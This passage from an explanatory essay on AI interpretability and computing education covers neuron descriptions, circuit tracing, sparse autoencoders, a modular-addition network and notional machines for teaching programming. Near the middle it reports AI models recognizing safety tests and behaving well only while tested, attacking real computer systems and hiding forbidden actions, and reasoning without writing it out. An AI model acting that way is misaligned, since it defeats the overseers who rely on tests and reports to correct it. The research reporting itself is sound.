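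They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into modes by their role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The two modes may count as related, since both words contain the letters "ado".

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage of text, and it was right 95% of the time against random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in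 a collection of ten billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The simulation result covers only strong activations, and the neuron descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. They consider this tolerable because neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "western American states" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but not from passages about Utah.

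### Replies and further tests

The best-known objections date from October, before the Goodfire team published these measurements. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

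The November measurements partly answer Potts's charge of a hunch. They do much less to address Hilton's figure for the share of a model's workings that researchers can explain. Even if every neuron had a label, most of those workings might remain unexplained.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) later repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out one expert that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule to about 18%.

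Weak activations are also a problem for the descriptions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as the features of a specially trained second network when both are judged only by their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the whole range of activations. Neurons also rarely respond specifically to very narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching trained feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron did so in almost none.

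Some neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts when judged by what activates them, but not when judged by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, activates both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In each case it makes the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe this neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

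*Darkness Visible* (2026) identified the jobs of 27 neurons in GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI released in 2019, and classed about 3,040 others as entangled. The 27 direct the flow of the computation, and the entangled ones hold its content. This result is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's thesis as a general law, though it may fit the narrower claim that newer architectures are easier to read.

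Superposition may also exist outside the neurons, in the residual stream. This is a shared list of numbers to which every layer of a language model adds its results, and from which later layers take their inputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than among the neurons, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. If so, each neuron could have a clear function even though the signals between neurons overlapped.

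All these results also depend on the texts researchers use. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model first meets in a prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. These cases matter because people most want explanations when a model does something unexpected, and a description that fits ordinary text could fail then.

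The premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts now looks too strong. Most neurons in recent models seem to have a main function that a person can describe, at least when they fire strongly. This weakens the usual argument, but it doesn't show that a person can read such a model.

### From neurons to a program

To know which program the staircase network carries out, a reader needs its connections as well as descriptions of its neurons. One neuron counts the switches that are up, and the other detects when both are up. These descriptions are complete and correct, and they remain so if the second neuron's outgoing weight changes from −2 to −1. But with both switches up, the output is now 2 − 1 = 1, so the light is on whenever at least one switch is up, and the network computes "or" instead of exclusive-or. With a weight of 0, the network counts the switches that are up.

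This is easy for two neurons, but large models have too many neurons to read one at a time, just as they have too many parameters. In the largest Gemma 3 model, a reader who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than three days to read their names, before looking at any connections.

Explaining a narrow choice takes far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied what makes Llama 3.1 continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". About 200 neurons almost fully accounted for choices of this kind when the researchers held the others at their average activations. The figure of 286,000 is larger because it is the number of neurons needed to preserve everything the model predicts about the next token, not just a choice between two verb forms.

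*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which six neurons, together with four that are always on, largely preserve a model's prediction after all other neurons in the same six layers are removed. The study leaves many of its prompts unexplained, perhaps because the method missed the relevant neurons or because no small group was responsible.

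Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can therefore both be roughly right. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very few of the ways neurons combine.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

Explaining an output means searching for the inputs or neurons responsible, and complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem requires, sets limits on that search. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared several kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. Two of the problems they studied were finding the fewest inputs that must be flipped to change the output, and finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs that settles the output whatever the other inputs are. If a light is on whenever at least one switch is up, "the first switch is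 up" is a sufficient reason for its being on, but under exclusive-or no single switch is ever a sufficient reason.

| Task | Single neuron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the fewest inputs to flip | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Harder still |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

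To change a single neuron's output, one can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would push the sum in the desired direction, and flip the most effective first. This fails for a network with hidden layers because neurons can act as logic gates. In the staircase network, for example, h₂ computes "and". With enough gates, someone can build a network that outputs "yes" only for the solutions of a given logic puzzle. Finding which inputs to flip to get a "yes" then requires solving the puzzle.

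The table also gives a reason to doubt that decision trees are fully transparent. A person can follow one path through a tree in 12 questions, but some of those questions may not have affected the result, and finding the shortest list of questions that determines it can be hard.

These results assume that P ≠ NP, an unproven claim meaning roughly that some puzzles whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. They do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such puzzles are to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved that hypothesis, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. The results on explanations also concern the worst case. A network built to encode a puzzle may be much harder to explain than one that learned to tell cups from pens, and no theorem establishes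 how hard the typical trained network is to explain.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many of the searches researchers want to run on neurons, such as finding the smallest set that reproduces an output, are also hard in the worst case. In many cases even getting close to the best answer is hard. So although Arora and colleagues found that 200 neurons are enough to choose a verb, a smaller set may also be enough, and no known method can efficiently rule this out for every network.

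Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham also identified easier tasks. One is to find a set of neurons that reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron necessary for doing so. An algorithm can find such a set quickly, but many of the other neurons in it may be irrelevant.

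## What researchers have recovered from inside models

Finding an explanation can be very hard in the worst case, but researchers have worked out how some networks do particular jobs. They call this reverse engineering, a term from software, where programmers try to turn a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues (2021), in a passage that testingthewaters quotes, hoped to do something similar with language models. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, explains the method. Researchers split a model into circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. They then describe exactly what each circuit computes and test whether it has the effects they expect.

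The comparison with binaries is a little misleading because a learned model, unlike most binaries, has no original source code to recover. Researchers have to write its description for the first time, and can judge it only by how well it matches what the network does.

### A small network that adds

The most complete result of this kind concerns modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a dial with 113 numbers, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and the count returns to 0 at 113 (example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In Python, this is `(a + b) % 113`.

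In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do the same thing from examples. The network was a very small transformer, the type behind most language models, with one attention layer and 512 neurons. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 parameters, eleven times as many as Ellis's cup-and-pen classifier. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. It eventually answered nearly all of the unseen pairs correctly, so it could not simply have stored the answers.

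The algorithm they found in the weights uses trigonometry. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, each number n belongs at mark k × n, going round the dial as often as necessary, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 14, the number 55 belongs at mark 92 and the number 71 at mark 90. Turning a hand by 92 marks and then by another 90 leaves it at mark 69, and the only number that belongs there is 13.

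The network does not store mark numbers. It converts each input into the coordinates of its mark, which are a cosine and a sine. With w = 2πk/113, the attention layer and the neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer gives every possible answer c a score, which depends on how close its mark is to the hand:

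cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1, but the number 21 scores 0.998 because it sits at mark 68 on this dial, right beside the hand. A single dial therefore barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. The network uses five dials, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The table gives the dials equal weight for simplicity.

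| Frequency | Score of 13 (right) | Score of 21 (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Numbers that are neighbours on one dial are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

### Testing the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues looked for several kinds of evidence, because a clever explanation of a network can be wrong. The part of the network that converts inputs into coordinates had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

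They also replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten patterns from what the neurons passed on, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

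The interventions are the stronger evidence, because a periodic pattern could exist in a network without affecting its answers. The explanation is still incomplete, because the formulas do not fit the other 79 neurons well and the five dials leave 5% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect learning that didn't show up in test results. Early in training, the network had memorized its examples and did badly on new pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, a delayed jump called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. They found that the trigonometric circuit had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that pushes weights towards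 zero, removed the memorized answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats the overall change as a shift from rote memorization to "principled understanding".

The same circuit appeared in networks with other depths and dial sizes, but it is not the only possible one. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes how Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on this task. They named one "Clock", because it resembles the way people read a clock, and the other "Pizza". As with the two staircase networks, a person cannot tell from the task alone which algorithm a network has learned.

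### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain how a model performed one regular task. A language model deals with a vast number of subjects, and its neurons were thought to mix concepts together. From 2023 on, much of the field used sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts, though whether neurons mix them is now disputed.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any one time. To build one, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point inside it, which form a list x. The encoder turns x into a list of features f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

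f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the weights W and V and the biases b and c to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalizes the use of many features. People or AI models then read the passages in which each feature was most active and label the feature.

The earlier superposition example, in which one number h = x₁ − x₂ carried two facts, shows what the second part does. A sparse autoencoder with two features could rebuild h as f₁ − f₂. If only the first fact is true, h is 1, and feature values of 1 and 0 rebuild it exactly. Values of 3 and 2 also rebuild it exactly, but with λ = 0.1 their penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Training therefore favours the pair with a single active feature, which corresponds to the one true fact. The penalty also makes the rebuilt number slightly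 too small, because with the decoder fixed, the loss is lowest at f₁ = 0.95.

Errors matter more in practice than this example suggests. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a language model's real activations with the rebuilt ones at a single layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. So a sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of convincing labels and still miss much of what the model uses.

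*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, lists other known failures. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and retraining from different random numbers can produce different features. This last problem casts doubt on the idea that the features are the model's real building blocks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this turned out to be mostly false. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the features models have for whether they know facts about a particular person or thing.

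### Tracing circuits in a language model

A list of features, like a list of a machine's parts, doesn't show how they connect. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, is meant to show those connections. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to replace the model's neurons. The transcoder has 30 million features and learns to reproduce what the layers of neurons compute. The researchers then run the model on a chosen prompt. Wherever the transcoder gets the activations wrong, they add an error term to make up the difference, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. For that one prompt, the assembled version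 gives the same output as the original.

Next, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a network diagram with features as points and contributions as lines. It is usually far too big to read, so they delete the weaker parts and group related features by hand.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued with "Austin". The graph showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, but also a path with an intermediate step. On that path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

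The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and switched on the features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if the state played no part in the answer.

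Another prompt asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned or the replacement had no feature for the planned word.

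### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a model adds two-digit numbers. To find out what the features meant, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for the approximate size of a sum appears as a diagonal band, while a feature for particular last digits appears as a grid of dots.

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model used parallel paths. One path combined the approximate sizes of the two numbers to estimate a total in the low nineties. Another worked out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

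Neither path is enough by itself. But if the rough estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. The last-digit path is modular addition again, this time on a dial with ten numbers.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach that method, and the training text no doubt contains many explanations of it, but the traced paths contain no carrying step. A student who relied on the reply to learn how the model adds would be misled, even though the method it describes is correct.

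### Training a model to be readable

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing both try to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training itself. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections for a person to follow.

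One of their test tasks was closing quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The circuit that remained for this one is small enough to describe in full. One neuron becomes active at any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. When the text is about to close, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies over the second neuron's signal. The model then outputs a mark of that type. When the researchers removed this circuit and kept the rest of the network, the network failed at the task.

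For another task, in which the model has to keep track of nested brackets, researchers recovered a circuit that averaged a signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long enough text would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Predicting an error that nobody had yet seen is a demanding test of an explanation.

The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. At a fixed size, forcing more weights to zero made a model easier to read but less capable. Making the model bigger eased this trade-off, though the researchers had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in these models, most of the computation remained unexplained. A few weeks later, the DeepMind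 team wrote that it saw no sign of such methods becoming efficient enough for the most capable models.

### What the explanations leave out

According to the University of Oxford, the November 2026 survey led by its researchers proposes judging an explanation by how accurately it identifies the processes involved, how much it covers, whether it is consistent, whether tests can verify it and how easily people can understand it.

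Accuracy and completeness can conflict with ease of understanding. The account of the addition network is accurate and nearly complete, but it is much harder to follow than the line of Python that does the same job. A reader can understand the Dallas diagram in a minute, partly because the researchers merged many features into a few groups and dropped the weaker connections. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

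Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems. An attribution graph, for example, explains one token of output for one prompt, so an answer of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs, each pruned and labelled separately. Models that work as agents write long chains of reasoning, call other programs and react to the results, so the cause of an action may be thousands of tokens earlier. The cause may even be chance, because models usually pick each token partly at random.

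An explanation also doesn't guarantee control. When an experimenter switches off one component of a network, other components can make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. Removing a correctly identified harmful circuit therefore may not stop the behaviour. Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. Conversely, researchers can sometimes control a behaviour without understanding much about it, which was one reason two of the leading teams changed direction.

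### Why two teams changed their aims

Neel Nanda did most of the work of decoding the addition network. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote, announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks. The team said that progress, including its own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders and related methods still made large errors that showed no sign of going away, and most techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps.

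The team's main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's usual safety tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a list of numbers that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers did not know how the model recognized tests. The simple vector worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

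DeepMind's team now starts from a practical problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it and tries the simplest methods first. For example, researchers might train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues can discover it. The team calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by its results on such tasks.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Until now, investigators could often read the reasoning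 that a model writes out before it answers. That text may reveal less in future, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Narrower aims do not guarantee useful results either. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcript. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) had more success with individual neurons. These usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seem to hide it instead.

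### The case for continuing

Many researchers still want the full explanation. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in the same online review as the definition above, estimates their number as equivalent to 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

Some object to how DeepMind proposes to measure progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model take more effort than methods that don't, yet have to compete with them on the same practical tasks. Work that scores well on those tasks will then survive, even if it explains nothing. A reader commenting on the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that the uses of the greatest discoveries are almost impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years, roughly the time frame in which the DeepMind team wants its work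 to prove useful.

This is a fair point about basic science, but it would justify any line of research, including unproductive ones. DeepMind's standard is also broader than the critics suggest, because it counts a successful prediction about a model's behaviour as a result even if it has no obvious use. The bracket circuit would meet this standard, because the researchers who discovered it used it to predict a mistake.

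Cammarata's more specific answer is that the field was studying the wrong thing. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are substitutes for a network, and they introduce errors of their own. If most neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study the network directly and have large numbers of AI agents run the experiments. That would remove the approximation error, one of DeepMind's main reasons for pessimism, and reduce the manual work. It would not address self-repair or behaviour that unfolds over thousands of tokens. So far nobody has explained a language model as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues explained their network of 512 neurons, which performs a task that can be written in one line of Python.

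## How people understand a program, and where tracing stops

A mental model is the picture in a person's head that they use to predict and explain what a system does. Their predictions can be accurate even when the picture is wrong about how the system works. A student who knows Python can use a mental model to predict the result of `(a + b) % 113` for any two numbers without running the code. With the same mental model, the student could predict nearly all the answers of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on this task, although the network gets them from sines and cosines.

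### Mental models and notional machines

In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman distinguishes mental models from conceptual models. Teachers, scientists and designers invent conceptual models to represent a system accurately, consistently and completely. People form mental models by using the system. These models have gaps, and people forget parts of them and confuse similar devices.

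Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Some explained that the extra presses might clear other registers, which was true of one of the machines. The habit took little effort and worked on every calculator, so nobody had to remember which one needed it. In Norman's view, a mental model has to work but need not be technically accurate. A person should be able to "run" it in their head to predict what the system will do.

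A notional machine is a simplified account of how a program runs, designed for teaching. Du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk defined it in *The black box inside the glass box* (1981) as an idealized computer implied by the programming language a novice is learning. It should have few parts, which interact in ways a beginner can easily understand, and students should be able to watch some of those parts at work.

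The idea came from Edinburgh in the 1970s, where researchers taught the language Logo to children and trainee teachers. The learners typed on teleprinters without screens, so they saw very little of what the computer did. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* (Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a page from the team's manual and describes its drawings. One analogy was a worker who took in the inputs through his ears, carried out the action with his hands and gave the result through his mouth. The team did not test whether this approach worked better than other ways of teaching, and some learners found Logo harder than the researchers had expected.

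A whole class can share a notional machine because it exists outside the student, on a whiteboard or in a manual. Teachers have to infer a student's mental model from what the student predicts, says or draws. *Planning on Paper* (2026) describes teaching as trying to align the mental model with the notional machine. It also cites Juha Sorva, a computing education researcher, who observed that one student may hold several contradictory mental models of the same notional machine. Some authors blur the two terms. *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education* (Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues, 2021), for example, explains a notional machine as a mental model of what the computer does.

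### Tracing a loop by hand

To trace a program is to work through it line by line, writing down what each variable holds. This one counts how often "free" occurs in a three-word message:

```python
words = ["free", "lunch", "free"]
count = 0
for i in range(3):
    if words[i] == "free":
        count = count + 1
print(count)
```

A notional machine for this program needs only a few rules. A variable is a labelled box that holds one value. `range(3)` supplies the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and the computer runs the indented lines once for each. `words[i]` is the word at position i, counting from 0. The line under `if` runs only when the comparison is true. For `count = count + 1`, the computer works out the right-hand side, then puts the result in the box labelled `count`.

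| Pass | i | words[i] | count afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | free | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | lunch | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | free | 2 |

The loop then ends and the program prints 2. With the same rules, the student can predict how changes to the program would affect its output. If `count = 0` moved to the start of the loop, the count would reset to zero on every pass and the program would print 1. If `print(count)` moved to the end of the loop, the program would print 1, 1 and 2.

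A right answer doesn't prove that the student has the right mental model. A student who believes that Python counts from 1, both in `range(3)` and in lists, will number the passes 1, 2 and 3 but still correctly predict 2. The mistake will show up only in some other program, such as one that prints `i`.

Imagining variables as boxes also leads to mistakes when two names refer to the same list. After `a = [1]` and `b = a`, adding an item to `b` also changes `a`, but a student who imagines two boxes will expect `a` to stay the same. A teacher needs a more detailed notional machine to explain this. *SimpliPy* (2025) presents one based on a mathematical definition of part of Python, with rules that students apply directly to the lines of code.

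Understanding a program also takes more than tracing it. In the seminar report *Notional Machines and Programming Language Semantics in Education* (Guzdial, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2019), Cunningham and Guzdial distinguish a program's structure (its text and the standard patterns in it), its behaviour (how it runs) and its function (what it is for). Tracing exercises teach students to get from structure to behaviour, but courses seldom teach the step from behaviour to function. For example, the table above doesn't contain the idea "count the frees", so a student has to recognize it.

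Students seem to look for a program's purpose. Cunningham's team interviewed 13 beginners about what they had drawn during a programming exam. Those who had not drawn a trace often said they had worked out what the code was meant to achieve.

### Rule-driven and data-driven thinking

Many schools teach programming as part of computational thinking, which means framing problems so that a computer can solve them. In 2021 Matti Tedre, Peter Denning and Tapani Toivonen distinguished a rule-driven kind, which they called CT 1.0, from a data-driven kind, CT 2.0.

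*Expanding the Scope of Computational Thinking in Artificial Intelligence for K-12 Education* (Kafai and Grover, 2026) describes two ways of working. In computational thinking (CT) 1.0, a student formalizes the problem, designs an algorithm, writes it as a stepwise program and runs it. In CT 2.0, the student describes the job, collects data, cleans and labels it, trains a model and evaluates the result. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Computational Thinking 2.0*, a summary for teachers, explains how this difference affects correctness, debugging and transparency.

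| | Rule-driven (CT 1.0) | Data-driven (CT 2.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | The program gives the required output or it doesn't | The model is right to some measured degree |
| Debugging | Trace the program until the faulty step appears | Study inputs and outputs, then change the data or settings |
| Transparency | Anyone who knows the language can follow each instruction | Nobody can follow the parameters to a reason |

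In the row on correctness, "degree" can refer to two things. A classifier may give one picture a score of 95% for "cat", and it may label 95% of a set of test pictures correctly. One of these measurements can be high while the other is low. In an example from the Foundation's summary, a model labels a cat "dog" with a score of 60%. That label is simply wrong, as the learned filter's was for the pizza message.

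Hand-written programs can also be right only to a degree. The Python message filter can follow its rule exactly and still let through any junk message that contains "meeting". Finding out how well it works means running it on labelled messages and counting the mistakes, just as for the learned filter. Tedre and colleagues mention school football robots, which cannot be "correct" but can win more or fewer matches. But anyone can check the learned addition network against the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers.

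So whether a program can be called correct depends mainly on whether its task has an exact specification. The contrast is still useful in practice, because people tend to choose machine learning for tasks without one, such as recognizing cats.

### The logical computer and the statistical model

Shapiro, Fiebrink and Norvig (2018), in *How Machine Learning Impacts the Undergraduate Computing Curriculum*, had already proposed that beginners learn about two notional machines, the classical logical computer and the statistical model. A person programs the logical computer by describing the steps, and can sometimes prove that they always give the right result. A person produces a statistical model by describing an objective and supplying examples, and then tests how well the result works. The column compares this with how physicists and chemists work.

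One of the suggested assignments uses both machines. Students train a model to recognize gestures that move the player's character in a game they have already programmed. The model classifies whether the player has gestured "up", and ordinary code determines what happens next. If the character doesn't move, the student has to work out whether the model or the code is at fault.

Teachers have far less material for the statistical model than for the logical computer. In the bachelor's thesis *Conceptual Bridges in Machine Learning*, Cristescu (2025) found nothing on machine learning in Fincher and colleagues' catalogue of notional machines. Cristescu then tested four analogies for parts of a neural network, one of which compared a hidden layer to a relay team on an assembly line. Novices who read an analogy as well as a definition did not learn significantly more than those who read only the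 definition. With 23 participants and one question before and after each explanation, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

### A faulty loop and a faulty classifier

Suppose a student adapts the loop to messages of any length but writes `range(len(words) - 1)`. For "free lunch free", the program now prints 1. A trace shows that `i` takes only the values 0 and 1, so the program never checks the last word. This is an off-by-one error, one of the most common mistakes in programming.

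The student can also use the trace to work out which messages the fault affects. The count is one too low whenever the last word is "free", and right for every other message. Deleting "- 1" fixes the program for all messages, and the student can explain why.

Suppose a class trains an image classifier to tell cats from dogs and tests it on 200 new photos. It labels 184 correctly, or 92%. The students sort the 16 mistakes and notice that 10 are photos of black cats, although only 20 of the 200 photos show one. The classifier labels half of the black cats correctly and about 97% of the other photos.

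A trace would confirm that the network multiplied and added correctly, as it did for the photos it got right. The students need hypotheses about the data instead:

- The training set contained very few black cats.
- Most of the dogs in the training set were black.
- People photographed their black cats indoors, and the classifier has trouble with dark rooms whatever the colour of the cat.

The students can test the last idea without retraining, by photographing the same cats again in good light. To test the first, they might retrain with 50 more photos of black cats. Even if the new classifier gets 17 of the 20 right, that doesn't establish the cause, because the added photos also changed the balance between cats and dogs, and some of them probably showed dark rooms. A careful class would train another version with 50 extra photos of other cats for comparison. It would also use fresh test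 photos and check the black dogs, because retraining can change every parameter and may have made the classifier worse at recognizing them.

Tedre and colleagues contrast the systematic tracking of code with the trial and error of training a model. But the class did more than trial and error, since each test was a controlled experiment. Programmers also debug large hand-written systems by experiment, for instance by switching off one part at a time. The bigger difference is that students can use the trace to conclude something about every possible message, while they can use the tests only to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong on photos like those in the test.

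### Three meanings of "the program"

According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's summary, when a classifier labels a cat as a dog, learners can't find the line of code that caused the error "because there isn't one". This is usually true, but it depends on what "the program" means.

| Meaning | Where it comes from | What a trace shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | A programmer writes it | How each example changes the parameters |
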